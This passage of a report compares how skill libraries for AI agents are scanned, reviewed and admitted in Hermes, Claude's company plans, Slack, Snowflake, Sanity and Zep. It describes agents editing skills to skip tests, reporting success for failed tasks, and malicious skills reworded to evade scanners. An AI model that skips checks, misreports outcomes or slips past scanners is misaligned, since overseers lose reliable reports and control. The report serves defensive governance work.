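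Rescanning catches malicious text that a one-time trust decision would miss, but it doesn't address the patch to step 3. It adds almost no burden for the user because Hermes scans only what has changed.

A repository protects against that patch differently. A file saved in one engineer's copy doesn't reach anyone else until somebody commits and uploads the change, and many teams require a colleague to review it before it joins the main version. Nous Research also lists a repository as a possible target for create_dir. A team that wants its agents to contribute skills directly could use one instead of a network folder, which would keep saving separate from sharing.

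### Trust by source

A team can also publish a skill to a "tap", a GitHub repository from which Hermes users install skills. Hermes scans everything that it installs from a tap, a public registry or a web address, and the origin of a skill determines how much the findings count. Nous Research distinguishes four levels as of 24 October:

| Level | Origin | Treatment |
| - | - | - |
| builtin | Comes with Hermes | Always trusted |
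| official | Optional skills in Hermes's own repository | Same trust as builtin, with no third-party warning |
| trusted | Named collections, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and NVIDIA | Looser rules than for community skills |
| community | Everything else, including most marketplaces and newly added taps | The user can override lesser findings, but a "dangerous" rating blocks the skill |

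The `--force` option lets a user install a skill despite caution or warning findings, but it can't override a "dangerous" rating. If the scanner gives a harmless skill that rating, its author has to change the text. Releasebot's *Nous Research Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the notes for a test build of 25 November 2026, which list a new version of one plugin with "two sentences reworded for the skill scanner". The entry doesn't explain what was wrong with the sentences. The rewording may have been a small change to clear a false alarm, but someone could also try rewording a malicious skill to get it past the scanner.

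A company's own tap starts at the community level, and raising that level requires changing Hermes's source code. So the billing skill is scanned on each colleague's machine if they install it from the company's tap. Nous Research describes no such scan for the same file in a shared folder, though the company's engineers may well trust the tap and the folder equally.

These levels record where a skill came from and don't change with its results. They can become misleading because the agent can modify any skill in its local folder, including an installed one. Hermes scans a skill from a trusted collection at installation, but if the agent later patches it while both optional settings are off, Hermes doesn't scan the new text or ask anyone about it. Users can rescan installed skills with `hermes skills audit`, but only if they remember to run it.

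Hermes also compares each installed skill with the hash it recorded at installation and, if they differ, skips the skill in later updates to avoid overwriting local edits. The check doesn't distinguish the agent's edits from the user's, so one small patch by the agent could keep a skill from receiving its publisher's fixes until the user updates it with `--force`, which in this command replaces the local version.

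### The advisory SkillEvaluator scan

If users install NVIDIA's SkillEvaluator, Hermes also runs that tool's simplest checks, called Tier 1, on each skill from a registry, tap or web address when it is installed. These checks follow fixed rules and need no account with a model provider. They look for personal information, invisible characters that could hide instructions, faults in scripts and licence problems. A companion program, SkillSpector, adds a security check.

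This scan never blocks an installation. Hermes prints each finding with its file and line before asking the user to confirm the installation, and shows likely passwords and keys in red. Nous Research made the results advisory because the personal-information check has known false positives. It can flag `git@github.com`, the standard address for connecting to GitHub, as somebody's email address, and it also flags invented addresses in documentation. If the scan blocked installations, these errors would stop many harmless skills. If SkillEvaluator is missing, Hermes skips the scan without a message, so a user who sees no findings might think the skill had passed.

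This check is the one in Hermes most directly concerned with private data, but it does not run when an agent saves a skill it has written. If the billing script contains a customer's email address, the first person to see a warning may be a colleague installing the skill from the team's tap, where everyone with access can already read the address.

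## Company skill libraries: administrator approval in Claude, and verified marks in Slack and Snowflake

Whoever runs an OpenClaw or Hermes agent decides whether its skills need approval. On Claude Team and Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plans for companies, an organization's owners can decide for all members whether a second person must approve each skill submitted to the company library. This requirement is usually off by default, and colleagues can also share skills without going through the library. Slack and Snowflake have lighter controls, chiefly a mark that shows which skills an administrator has endorsed.

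### Provisioning by owners and publishing by members

Anthropic's first company-wide control was central provisioning. Anthropic's *Skills for organizations, partners, the ecosystem* presented this in December 2025 as a way to get "consistent, approved workflows". "Approved" meant that an administrator had uploaded the skill. The procedure was much the same on 13 November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*. An owner uploads a skill or writes one in the settings, and every member receives it at once. Members can switch it off but not delete it. Anthropic advises owners to try a skill on their own account before distributing it, but nobody else has to check it. On Enterprise plans, owners can instead give a skill to one group, such as marketing, by packing it into a plugin (a bundle of skills and other components installed as one unit).

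Members can create skills too, by hand or by describing what they want to Claude. Since 10 September 2026, Enterprise customers have also had smart reports, a beta feature that looks for repeated patterns in a team's work that may be worth turning into shared skills, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. An owner uses the Publishing setting to control how members' skills enter the library:

- Under "Requires review", an owner must approve each submission and each later version.
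- Under "Open", a submission enters the library without review, and anyone in the organization can install it.
- Under "Off", members can't submit skills, but owners can still add them.

If nobody has chosen a setting, the default depends on the plan, whether the organization scans skills for malicious content, and an older setting for sharing with the whole organization.

| Plan, as of 13 November 2026 | Default for publishing | Security scan before listing |
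| - | - | - |
| Team | Open, or Off if the older sharing setting was off | None |
| Enterprise with scanning on | Open | Yes |
| Enterprise with scanning off or unavailable | Requires review, or Open if the older sharing setting was on | None |

A Team organization on its usual default therefore has neither review nor scanning, because Anthropic offers scanning only on Enterprise plans. The only remaining check is each colleague's decision whether to install the skill, since authors can't have it installed automatically under "Open". This may be enough in a company of ten people. As of 27 November, Anthropic's course for administrators recommends fully open sharing for small or high-trust organizations whose members would check each other's work anyway.

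On Enterprise plans, the usual default is to use the scan instead of a human reviewer. A scan takes minutes and avoids reviewer fatigue, but like the scanners in OpenClaw and Hermes, it would miss the billing skill's skipped tests. An owner who wants both checks has to select "Requires review".

### What the reviewer sees

Owners can review submissions. On Enterprise plans, so can members whose custom role includes the right to manage "Libraries", a permission that Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* describes as of 19 October. When reviewers open a request, they see:

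- every file in the skill, including its scripts
- for an update, the changes since the published version
- the result of the security scan, if the organization has one
- up to three possible duplicates, each with a reason and a link
- the author's proposal for how to offer the skill

The submitted version can't be changed. Its author can keep editing a personal copy, but those edits don't reach the organization until the author submits them. Like OpenClaw's former rule, this prevents a skill from changing after a reviewer reads it and before they decide on it. The screen also gives the reviewer far more information than OpenClaw's old approval prompt did.

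The duplicate check is advisory, so reviewers can approve a skill that it flags. Authors never see the warning, which seems a pity because they are often best placed to explain how two skills differ.

Reviewers also decide whether the skill goes to everyone or to particular groups, and whether it is "Available to install", "Installed by default" or "Required". Clicking "Approve" both admits the skill and applies these settings. Approval doesn't extend what a member's agent may do because, according to Anthropic's course, a plugin can't give members a connector (a link to an outside service such as Google Drive) or a capability that their groups lack.

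### One skill from submission to update

Suppose the engineer in the billing example asks Claude to turn that afternoon's release into a skill, and the company requires review. Anthropic's *Use skills in Claude*, as of 24 November, describes the author's side of the process.

1. The engineer clicks "Publish to org", proposes "Installed by default" and adds a note for the reviewer. The skill's status becomes "pending". The engineer can continue to use it, edit the personal copy or withdraw the submission.
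2. The reviewer knows the billing service and objects to step 3. The scan has found nothing, but the screen lists another agent's "release-billing" as a possible duplicate. The reviewer clicks "Request changes" and asks the engineer to restore the tests, limit the description to billing and borrow one step from the other skill.
3. The engineer submits a corrected version. The reviewer approves it for the billing group only, as "Available to install", and the engineer receives an email. The organization now manages the published skill, which stays in the library even if the engineer leaves.
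4. Months later, the company replaces its job queue. The engineer corrects step 1 in the personal copy. Colleagues stay on the approved version, which still pauses the old queue, until the engineer publishes again and a reviewer approves the change. Then everyone who uses the skill gets the new version automatically.

The fourth step shows a drawback of the gate. Reviewers can stop a bad edit before it reaches anyone else, but a good correction is also delayed, and the engineer may forget to submit it because the personal copy already works. Anthropic's documentation gives no figures on how long reviews take or how many submissions reviewers send back.

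The outcome also depended on finding a reviewer who knew billing. Another reviewer might have accepted "they time out" as a sensible reason for step 3 and approved it. The mistake would then have spread quickly, because Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads the skills a member has enabled in Claude when a session starts and checks for changes about every ten minutes.

According to the administrators' course, removing an approved skill from the library permanently deletes every version for everyone, and people who use it lose it immediately. To stop a skill temporarily, an owner can set its access to "Not available". Owners can also view a skill's version history, but Anthropic's instructions don't mention restoring an older version from it. A reviewer may therefore have to find the earlier text and publish it again, which is harder than using OpenClaw's single undo button.

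### Routes that skip the reviewer

Several ordinary ways of passing on a skill involve no reviewer, even in an organization that has selected "Requires review".

| Route to other people | Approval by a second person | Security scan | Later versions |
| - | - | - | - |
| A member publishes under "Requires review" | Yes | Enterprise only | Wait for approval |
| An owner or other reviewer publishes | No | Enterprise only | Need no approval |
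| A member shares with colleagues or a group | No, but each recipient must switch the skill on | Enterprise only | Arrive at the next use |
| A developer uploads through the API | No | None | Take effect at the next request unless the developer has pinned a version |

Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, a guide for administrators, tells companies to establish "separation of duties" so that authors don't review their own skills. The course likewise states that "no one can approve their own" submission. This is literally true, but only because a reviewer's own submission never enters the queue. Anthropic explains that it goes into the library as soon as the reviewer clicks "Publish to org", or once it passes a scan if the organization has scanning on.

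Appointing more reviewers therefore shortens the queue, but it also lets more people publish their own skills without review. The "Libraries" permission covers the whole library, so a finance specialist appointed to check finance skills can also publish an engineering skill to the entire company. Permissions from different roles add up, so an administrator can't use one role to remove a permission that another grants. A company that wants to follow the guide has to make its own rule, for example that reviewers ask a colleague to read a skill before they publish it.

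Sharing between colleagues bypasses more of the process. It is on by default for Team plans and for Enterprise plans that haven't set a preference, except those with regulated configurations. A shared skill stays off until the recipient enables it, and recipients can't edit it. But when the author saves a new version, all recipients get it the next time they use the skill. Anthropic advises people to read a colleague's skill before enabling it, but this only helps with the version they read. If the engineer shares a sound billing skill on Monday and Claude edits it on Tuesday to skip the tests, the colleagues' agents will skip the tests too, before the colleagues have had a chance to read the change.

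Owners can't easily supervise skill sharing. The settings show them each shared skill's name, sharing status and scan status but not its contents, and the audit log records only who shared it with whom. Sharing with a whole group is available only on Enterprise plans and is off by default. Once an administrator turns on group sharing, a skill can reach a department without anyone approving it.

The older organization-wide shares create a smaller gap. While Publishing is "Off", Claude hides them from everyone except their authors. If an owner switches to "Requires review", they become visible to everyone again without being reviewed. An owner who chooses "Requires review" out of concern about unreviewed skills should check the list of these shares first.

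Companies that build their own agents on the Claude API, which lets other software use the model, have a separate store of skills shared across each workspace. If a program's request doesn't name a version of a skill, Claude uses the newest, so any upload by a colleague "immediately changes what production agents run". A developer could upload an experimental version of a billing skill, and the company's live billing agent would follow it on its next job.

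The guide recommends pinning every production skill to a tested version, keeping the previous version available, and comparing checksums (hashes of the files) with those of the reviewed copy. These are sound precautions, but each developer has to remember them, whereas the company library keeps members on the approved version automatically.

### What Claude's scan covers

The scan entered beta on 6 August 2026. Anthropic's *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*, as of 5 November, states that it is on by default for Enterprise organizations that hadn't chosen a setting before 2 October. Claude reads the files in an isolated environment, usually for one or two minutes, and gives one of three results:

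- "Pass" lets the skill install normally.
- "Warn" means that Claude couldn't fully verify the skill. People can use it after acknowledging a caution.
- "Fail" means that Claude found malicious content. The skill is blocked.

Claude also blocks a skill while its scan is unfinished. The scan looks for skills built to misuse their access, and Anthropic warns that it won't catch a skill that behaves in unintended ways without being malicious.

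A larger limitation for agent-written skills is that, as of 5 November, scanning applies to "third-party" skills that somebody uploads but not to skills that a member creates with Claude. Anthropic relies on the model's own safeguards for those, yet they can also carry instructions planted in material that Claude handled. According to Anthropic's publishing page of 13 November, which doesn't mention this exception, each version submitted to the library is scanned. The two pages may describe different stages, creation and submission, but neither explains whether skills created with Claude are scanned when a member submits them. A reviewer can check the scan result on the request.

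The scan also skips skills that were in the organization before scanning began, until somebody edits them. Owners can turn scanning on or off for each custom role, so members in a role without it can apparently upload skills unscanned. Scanning is unavailable to organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, to those that have Anthropic retain no data, and to those that manage their own encryption keys. These organizations, which probably include many of the companies with the most sensitive data, don't get the duplicate check either, so careful human review matters more for them.

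Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether an owner can allow a skill that failed its scan. The 25 October edition of *Skills for enterprise* mentions no exception to the block on such skills. The 26 October edition adds that owners, and members who can manage libraries, can allow some of them. On 13 November, the publishing page still stated that a blocked skill "can't be approved for the organization at this time".

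The scanning page largely explains the difference. Anthropic is introducing an "Allow anyway" button gradually, so only some organizations have it. With it, an owner or library manager can allow one version of a blocked skill, but Claude scans the next version afresh. It is unclear whether a reviewer can then approve the allowed version for the library, because the publishing page still tells the author to fix the skill and resubmit it.

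Such an override is useful because scanners do block harmless skills, as the evidence from public registries shows. But when an owner allows a version, even after only a quick look, the scan's banner disappears for everyone with access to it, and colleagues can't tell from the skill that it ever failed the scan.

### Anthropic's checklist and tests

The enterprise guide asks for much more than the product enforces. Before a company deploys any skill, including one from its own staff, the guide asks a reviewer to complete eight steps:

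1. Read every file in the folder.
2. Run the scripts in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compare their behavior with the skill's stated purpose.
3. Look for instructions to ignore safety rules, hide actions from users or behave differently for particular inputs.
4. Search for network calls.
5. Check for passwords and keys written into the files.
6. List the commands and tools the skill tells Claude to use, and consider the risk of combinations, such as reading files and sending data.
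7. Confirm that web addresses lead where they should.
8. Look for any pattern that reads sensitive data and passes it on, including through Claude's replies.

The guide also rates warning signs. Scripts are a high concern because they run with full access to their environment, and file paths outside the skill's folder are a medium concern. The billing skill would be rated high for scripts/check.sh whether the script was harmless or stole passwords, so reviewers can use the rating to decide what to inspect, but not to judge whether it is safe. Nearly all eight steps concern security, so a reviewer could complete them without asking whether skipping the tests is a good idea.

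Anthropic relies on evaluations. Authors have to submit three to five representative queries with each skill, covering requests that should activate it, requests that shouldn't and ambiguous cases. The company runs these queries on every Claude model it uses, first with the skill alone and then alongside its existing skills. It assesses whether the skill activates at the right times, works by itself, doesn't interfere with other skills, gets Claude to follow its instructions and produces good results.

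Even three queries can expose faults that occur nearly every time. If SKILL.md refers to a file that isn't in the folder, the first run will probably fail. If the billing skill's description still reads "Use for any release", a request to release the company website will probably activate it. Testing on several models may also show that a small model misreads an instruction that a larger one follows.

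Small sets of requests are much worse at revealing occasional failures. If a skill fails on one realistic request in five, the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 67% with five independent requests (1 − 0.8⁵) and 49% with three. If it fails on one request in twenty, five requests reveal the fault only 23% of the time, and a company would need 59 requests for a 95% chance. Five successes in a row are weak evidence of reliability because, at the usual 95% confidence level, they are still compatible with a failure rate as high as about 45%.

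These figures assume that the queries are a random sample of real work. An experienced tester who chooses difficult cases can do better than the figures suggest. Under the guide, though, authors supply the queries, and an author who tests only what the skill was written to handle will do worse. The five queries also have to test whether the skill activates, so perhaps only two or three test the procedure itself. A reviewer could improve the set with little effort by adding one query that the author hasn't seen.

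The testers' definition of success matters as much as the number of queries. Step 3 affects every billing release, so a single trial would expose it if the testers checked that the integration tests had run. If they check only that the release finished, the skill will pass every time, and will finish faster than a correct one. A customer's account number in a script may never appear in the results, so reading the files is the better way to find it. Anthropic also recommends repeating the evaluations periodically, because workflows and models change.

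Testing beside other skills is the most valuable part of the rule, and probably takes the most work. The new skill's own queries can show that Claude chooses it when it should. To learn whether Claude also chooses it when it should choose another skill, the company has to rerun the other skills' queries. With 40 existing skills and five queries each, that means 200 runs for every candidate, or 600 if the company uses three models. Software can do most of this, but someone has to build it and judge the unclear results. Each skill's queries also help protect it from being displaced by later additions to the library.

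None of this appears on the review screen, which has no field for test results, though an author can summarize them in the note to the reviewer. The guide recommends an internal registry that lists each skill's purpose, owner, version, dependencies and latest evaluation. It also says every new version should first pass the full set of tests and undergo a full security review. If a company requires this even for a one-word correction, people may stop submitting corrections.

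### Verified and certified marks

Slack puts more trust in the people who manage skills and has less formal review. Its built-in assistant, Slackbot, follows skills that members add to their own list. According to Slack's undated help page, owners and administrators can make other members Skill Managers, who can see all the organization's skills, put them in the catalog, assign them to groups and mark them as verified.

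Only managers can add a skill to the catalog, but Slack describes no submission queue, version comparison or required check. The verified label helps people find the best skill for a task, such as making a presentation in the company's style. Slack sets no criteria for verification, so a manager might verify a skill after testing it for a week or just because a director likes it.

Slack's controls are weaker for updates. When a manager automatically enables a skill for a group or for everybody, any later change applies immediately. Slack doesn't describe another approval or explain whether a verified skill keeps its mark after an edit. If an update removed the billing skill's tests, every agent in the group would presumably follow the new text at once. Managers can see how often people use each skill and how many have added it, so they can tell where a mistake would matter most, but not whether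 the skill works.

By default, Slack members can also share skills with people in other organizations and add skills that outsiders share with them. An owner can turn off either kind of sharing. Until then, a single member can send a private procedure outside the company or bring in an unknown one.

Snowflake, a data platform company, ties its verified mark to a specific version of a skill. Its agent, CoCo, has had shared skills since 24 July 2026, when *Skill and plugin sharing in CoCo (Public Preview)* (2026) announced them. Snowflake's *Why Sharing Skills Across a Team Is Harder Than It Looks* is a first-person account by a user with eleven skills. CoCo drafted most of them, including a couple based on sessions in which the user had already done the work by hand.

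Publishing a skill in CoCo took one command and two prompts. One prompt set which role could use the skill and defaulted to PUBLIC. The other set whether people browsing the catalog could find it and defaulted to yes. The user nearly accepted both defaults without reading the prompts. A user who does that makes an agent-written skill widely available before anyone else has looked at it.

An administrator with the account's highest role can then certify the skill. Snowflake copies the certified version into a separate, centrally controlled database. New versions the author uploads don't inherit the certification. A link that doesn't specify a version delivers the latest certified version, or the latest version if none is certified.

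The certified mark therefore affects which text colleagues receive. If an administrator certifies the billing skill with its tests and the author's agent later removes them, people who follow an ordinary link still get the tests. Good corrections are delayed too, as in Claude's library. But certification doesn't control entry to the catalog, since an uncertified skill remains available to anyone whose role has access, and CoCo can suggest shared skills during a task.

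Snowflake claims in a promotional video that a certified skill has "the right tables, the right logic, the right output", and that reusing skills saves tokens and gives more consistent results. The video offers no measurements to support these claims. Certification records that an administrator endorsed a version. It is a reliable sign that the tables and logic are right only if that person knew the data and checked them, and someone with a company's highest database role may know little about how the finance team calculates revenue.

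A list of approved versions can also block skills rather than recommend them. *Govern the Skills Registry*, the software company JFrog's documentation for its skill store, gives the example of an agent that tries to use a skill called "api-helper". JFrog blocks it because no scan has finished and the version isn't on the project's list of permitted versions. Under such a policy, a new version can't be used until somebody adds it to the list, even if an earlier one was permitted. This protects a company from unnoticed updates better than a badge does, but someone has to keep the list current for every project.

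### Publishing without pull requests

Reviewers and strict version lists can also shut out the people who know the work. In *Skills are how your company works, written down for agents*, Knut Melvær, who works in marketing at Sanity, argues that most operational knowledge belongs to staff who aren't comfortable with GitHub or with pull requests, which programmers use to ask colleagues to review a change. Sanity sells a content management system and built its own skill library on it.

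At Sanity, an employee logs in to an editor with ordinary form fields, writes or changes a skill, either directly or with an AI assistant, names its owner and clicks "publish". A program then converts the skill to files and commits them straight to the main branch of a GitHub repository, all in one commit so that agents never receive half an update. The company's organization plugin for Claude picks up the change, and within minutes everyone at the company has the new version without reinstalling anything.

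Sanity therefore distributes skills through GitHub without pull request review. With this design, one plugin connected to a repository can deliver new versions to a whole company without an owner approving each one in Claude.

Melvær describes the benefit as procedures that "quietly got better while you weren't looking", but they can also get worse without anyone noticing. If an analyst's agent misunderstands a column in the data warehouse and the analyst publishes its explanation, every colleague's agent may use the wrong figures a few minutes later.

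Every edit is saved as a revision that records its author, time and changes, and users can restore an earlier version with one click. Like OpenClaw's undo, this lets people reverse a change after it is made, but here the change reaches a whole company. Melvær mentions an approval step and restricted publishing rights as options.

Open editing makes the most sense when the author is the expert. A recruiter who updates the interview procedure probably knows more about it than any administrator reviewing the change, and may not bother to write it down if that requires learning Git. For skills that move money or change production systems, the company could require approval and still keep the simple editor. An engineer who knows billing could then review a colleague's change in the same editor where it was written.

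## Zep and MemClaw: automatic admission followed by probation

Zep, which sells memory services for AI agents, announced Zep Agent Skills in November 2026. The service records what an agent does, waits for something other than the agent to confirm that a task succeeded, and writes a skill from the successful run. By default it admits the skill without asking anyone, and later successes and failures move the skill up or down in agents' search results. MemClaw, a similar product from Caura.ai, by default waits until three agents have run into the same problem and then asks a person to approve the skill.

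### From a recorded attempt to a candidate

Zep records an attempt at a task as a trace, which lists the model's turns, tool calls and tool results in order, along with the outcome that the agent software reports. Chalef and colleagues explain that Zep stores this outcome separately from its verification, because an agent can report success for a task that failed.

Verification can be absent, self-reported or independent. It counts as independent if a tool, an authorized person or an outside system such as a test suite checked the outcome. Zep assigns the level based on who submits the check and ignores any level stated in the submission. If an agent writes "the test suite confirmed this", Zep still records a self-report. Tools and outside systems can verify outcomes only after someone has registered them. Only independently verified successes can support a new skill.

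The retries of a task belong to the same "attempt family" as the first try. In the billing example, the two failed releases and the successful third one therefore count as one piece of evidence. Zep then turns the evidence into a candidate in five steps:

1. A model summarizes each finished trace and cites the recorded events behind each claim. Ordinary program code deletes any claim that it can't match to an event.
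2. A model in the role of "Reflector" proposes a change: a new skill, a patch, a merger of related skills, or a note that new evidence conflicts with an existing skill. It can also propose nothing. It cites events for each claim and replaces names and identifiers with placeholders.
3. Program code checks the citations. A scanner that combines fixed rules with a model then rejects proposals that contain private data or instructions copied from tool output.
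4. A model in the role of "Curator" decides whether the cited events support each claim, and compares the proposal with the skills already in use.
5. Zep writes the result as a SKILL.md package and scans it again. The package is now a candidate, which agents can't find.

Chalef and colleagues separated the Reflector from the Curator because checking a claim is a narrower task than writing a procedure, and because separate verdicts leave a record for auditors. A reviewer can read a version of the skill that marks the evidence for each cited field, while agents receive the skill without those marks.

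This process would improve the billing skill in some ways. The compiler must limit a skill to the tools and environments in its evidence, so "Use for any release" should become narrower. A customer's account number should become a placeholder, and the scanner should reject the draft if the number remains.

Step 3 could easily survive, though. If the company's deployment system confirms that the new version is running, the afternoon's work counts as an independently verified success. The trace also shows that the agent skipped the tests, so the Curator can cite events for that step. The citation is accurate, but it shows only that the agent skipped the tests before a successful release, not that skipping them was necessary or wise. Zep checks who sent a verification result, but doesn't establish that the result is true or that it covers everything the company cares about. If the verifier had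 also checked that the tests had run, the afternoon's work wouldn't have counted as evidence.

### Admission after one success

Before admitting a candidate, Zep checks the verification of its evidence, its stated scope, any conflicts with existing skills, and any evaluations the customer requires. In automatic mode, the default, a candidate that passes becomes active at once. If a check fails, the candidate waits for a person.

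Chalef and colleagues chose this default so that a lesson could help on the next run. Customers can require human approval for every candidate, for certain kinds of task, or for skills that use certain tools. The billing team could, for example, require approval only for skills that use the database migration tool. Approval must come from an authenticated person, not a program using an API credential. This prevents agents from applying their own proposals, as they could in OpenClaw.

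Zep doesn't run a candidate before admitting it. Chalef and colleagues consider this impractical because it would require a sandbox and working credentials for every customer's tools. Customers can run their own evaluations and send Zep the results. A failed evaluation rejects the candidate and any related changes from the same compilation, while a missing result keeps the candidate waiting. OpenClaw's former evaluators were weaker because a proposal could proceed if its evaluator crashed. If a customer hasn't set up evaluations, Zep may admit procedures that no agent has ever followed from the written text.

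Each admitted version has one of three maturity tiers:

| Tier | Condition |
| - | - |
| Provisional | One attempt family supports the skill |
| Corroborated | Two or more attempt families support it |
| Established | Its trust value, calculated from later use, reaches a threshold that can be configured |

Zep admits skills based on one attempt family because some procedures run so rarely that a second success might not come for a long time. Such a skill may work only for the case it came from, so the compiler applies stricter checks. The procedure must not keep any identifier from the original events, and the skill must stay within the tools and environments where it worked. The skill also starts lower in search results. When later runs support a compatible procedure, the Curator patches the skill or merges it with another, and its tier rises.

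Probation in Zep mainly means a lower search ranking. Zep can also retire a provisional skill that agents don't use. The provisional tier doesn't limit what an agent may do while following a skill, whereas some research designs tie permissions to tiers.

Zep ranks each skill by multiplying how well its name, description and scope match the agent's request by a "search weight":

```
w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t)
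```

n is the number of attempt families behind the skill, t is the number of verified uses since, and s is how many of those succeeded. The constant k sets how many uses the original evidence counts as. Chalef and colleagues don't give its value, so suppose it is 10. A new skill then starts at 0.50 with one supporting family, or 0.75 with three. Ten successful uses would raise the skill with one family to 0.75, while ten failures would lower it to 0.25.

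With these numbers, a new single-source skill ranks above an equally new skill with three supporting families only if its text matches the request more than 1.5 times as well. This handicap is reasonable when the library holds several suitable skills. But when the provisional billing skill is the only match, it ranks first whatever its weight, and the agent may follow it on the next release.

### The trust value and rarely used skills

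A skill becomes established through its trust value, a deliberately cautious estimate of how often it succeeds. Zep counts only uses whose success or failure has independent verification, and takes the lower bound of the 95% Wilson score interval, a standard range for a success rate measured on a limited number of trials. If s of t uses succeeded and p = s/t, the bound is:

```
L = ( p + z²/2t − z × √( p(1 − p)/t + z²/4t² ) ) / (1 + z²/t),   z = 1.96
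```

If every use has succeeded, the formula reduces to t/(t + 3.84). Ten successes in ten uses therefore give 10/13.84, or about 0.72.

| Verified uses | Successes | Observed success rate | Trust value |
| - | - | - | - |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 3 | 100% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.72 |
| 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 53 | 52 | 98% | 0.90 |

Chalef and colleagues don't publish the threshold. If a company chose 0.90, a skill would need 35 uses without a failure, and one failure would raise the requirement to 53 uses. Even a skill that works 95% of the time has about a 17% chance of succeeding on all of its first 35 uses (0.95³⁵).

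A support agent that handles hundreds of refunds a day could produce this evidence in an afternoon. A skill used once a month would need almost three years. A skill for closing the quarterly accounts would need nearly nine, and the accounting system may well have changed by then. Lowering the threshold to 0.70 reduces the requirement to nine perfect uses, which is still more than two years of quarterly accounts. The provisional label on such a skill therefore mostly reflects how rarely the task comes up. A company that needs to know sooner whether the skill works has to test it on prepared cases or ask someone who knows the work.

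The trust value of a skill with a long record also changes slowly. Suppose the billing skill has succeeded 35 times when the company replaces its job queue, and the next five releases fail. The skill's trust value drops from 0.90 to 0.74, still slightly above that of a new skill with ten successes in ten uses. Zep can act faster if the compiler detects the problem, because recording a conflict between new evidence and a skill removes the skill from search until the conflict is resolved.

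Zep assigns tiers to individual versions of a skill and links each use to a version, but Chalef and colleagues don't make clear whether a patched skill keeps its predecessor's trust value. Keeping it would apply the old version's record to a new, untested step, while resetting it would restart probation after every useful correction.

### Success with a skill and success because of it

The trust value measures how often tasks succeed when an agent uses the skill. The agent might have succeeded without the skill, and Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that only a controlled evaluation can estimate its causal effect.

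*Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026) shows how much a skill's success rate can overstate its benefit. An agent faced the same 240 situations with and without a skill. It succeeded both times in 204, only with the skill in 23, only without it in 7, and neither time in 6. A log of the skill's uses would record 227 successes in 240, or 94.6%, and Zep's formula would give a trust value of about 0.91, enough to pass a threshold of 0.90. But the agent also succeeded in 211 of the 240 situations, or 87.9%, without the skill. The skill's net benefit was therefore 16 extra successes, and that figure is uncertain because the agent tried each situation only once with the skill and once without it.

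The skills a company trusts most will therefore tend to be the ones used on its easiest tasks. A skill that raises success on a hard task from 20% to 60% may never become established, while one that adds nothing to a task agents already complete 98% of the time probably will. Search results have the same bias, because the search weight also rises with raw success.

A skill's effect can also depend on which other skills are used with it. *Not All Skills Help* (2026) gives the example of a rule for checking results that is harmless alone but harmful alongside a rule for paging through results that already does the same check. Its remedy is to include or omit each skill at random over many runs and compare the average results with and without it. This has to be repeated for each underlying model, because models interpret the same library differently. Doing it on a company's real jobs would also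 mean withholding a useful skill from some of them, so it is better done on test tasks.

A rough estimate of each skill's contribution may sometimes be enough to decide which skills to drop. In an experiment with *SkillForge* (2026), a system that trains an agent and its skill library together, the default method of dividing credit among skills agreed with a finer one on 269 of 290 retirement decisions. Switching the other 21 decisions changed overall success by only 0.1 points. This result comes from retirement decisions in test environments, where the system sees many runs, and it doesn't show that a raw success rate measures a skill's benefit.

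*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compared agents that kept their notes between puzzles with the same agents after a memory wipe. With the model GLM-5.3 Flash, keeping notes reduced the feedback needed by about 12% when familiar kinds of puzzle returned, with a confidence interval from a 3% increase to a 27% reduction. Replaying earlier examples, in a separate setup without the agent software, reduced it by 44%. When the researchers told the agent to check, save and reuse one program per puzzle, the reduction rose to 74%. Without the wiped-memory comparison, the first agent's successes might have looked like evidence that its notes were useful.

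### What Zep's experiments measured

Chalef and colleagues did compare models with and without skills, though they tested the whole service and not its admission rules. Claude Opus 5.5 first attempted every task, and the benchmarks' checkers verified the results. Zep compiled Opus's successful runs into skills and admitted them automatically. Three weaker models, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then attempted the same tasks with and without those skills, at several levels of reasoning effort.

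The weaker models' pass rates were 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points higher with skills in all 26 combinations of model, effort and benchmark. Most of the gain came from tasks that the stronger model had solved.

| Benchmark | Overall gain, in points | Gain on tasks the stronger model had solved | Gain on other tasks |
| - | - | - | - |
| τ³-bench, customer support for a bank (97 tasks) | 5.2 to 15.5 | 17.0 on those it solved every time | 0.6 on those it never solved |
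| AppWorld, code that operates simulated apps (147 tasks) | 4.5 to 18.8 | 5.9 to 22.2 on those whose run a skill cites | −1.4 to 2.1, and 9.0 in one case, on variants that no skill cites |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym, office and IT operations (625 tasks) | 8.4 to 11.4 | 11.0 to 18.2 | 2.0 to 5.6 |

For example, Claude Haiku 5.5 at medium effort went from passing 21.1% of the banking tasks to passing 36.6%, while the stronger model passed 57.2%. Only four of the eight banking results remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The banking skills also contained the names of tools that agents otherwise had to find in a knowledge base, so part of the gain may come from knowing those names rather than from following a better procedure.

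The pattern in the table suggests that the skills' content caused most of the improvement, since the longer prompt and extra tool that came with them were present on every task. The pattern also fits a realistic use, in which an expensive model solves a problem once and a cheaper one repeats the solution. But the three main benchmarks do not test transfer to new tasks, which a company needs when the next customer's request differs from the last.

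A smaller experiment does test transfer, using ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The small model Qwen3-8B learned from its own runs. Zep compiled 204 training games into 22 skills, and the model then played in rooms it hadn't seen. When every prompt contained the same worked example, often for a different chore, the skills raised its success rate from 42.8% to 75.4%. When the example matched the chore, they raised it from 74.6% to 82.8%. Much of the larger gain probably came from the skills supplying instructions that a better prompt would have included.

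None of these results isolates the effect of the gates. Chalef and colleagues didn't test a version without citations, scans, the Curator or the admission checks, and they don't report how many candidates each check stopped. In the main benchmarks, they also froze the library before the weaker models began and gave those models a list of skills in place of search, so trust values and search weights could not affect the results. The experiments show that Zep's compiled skills can help, but not whether a simpler service with no probation would have done as well.

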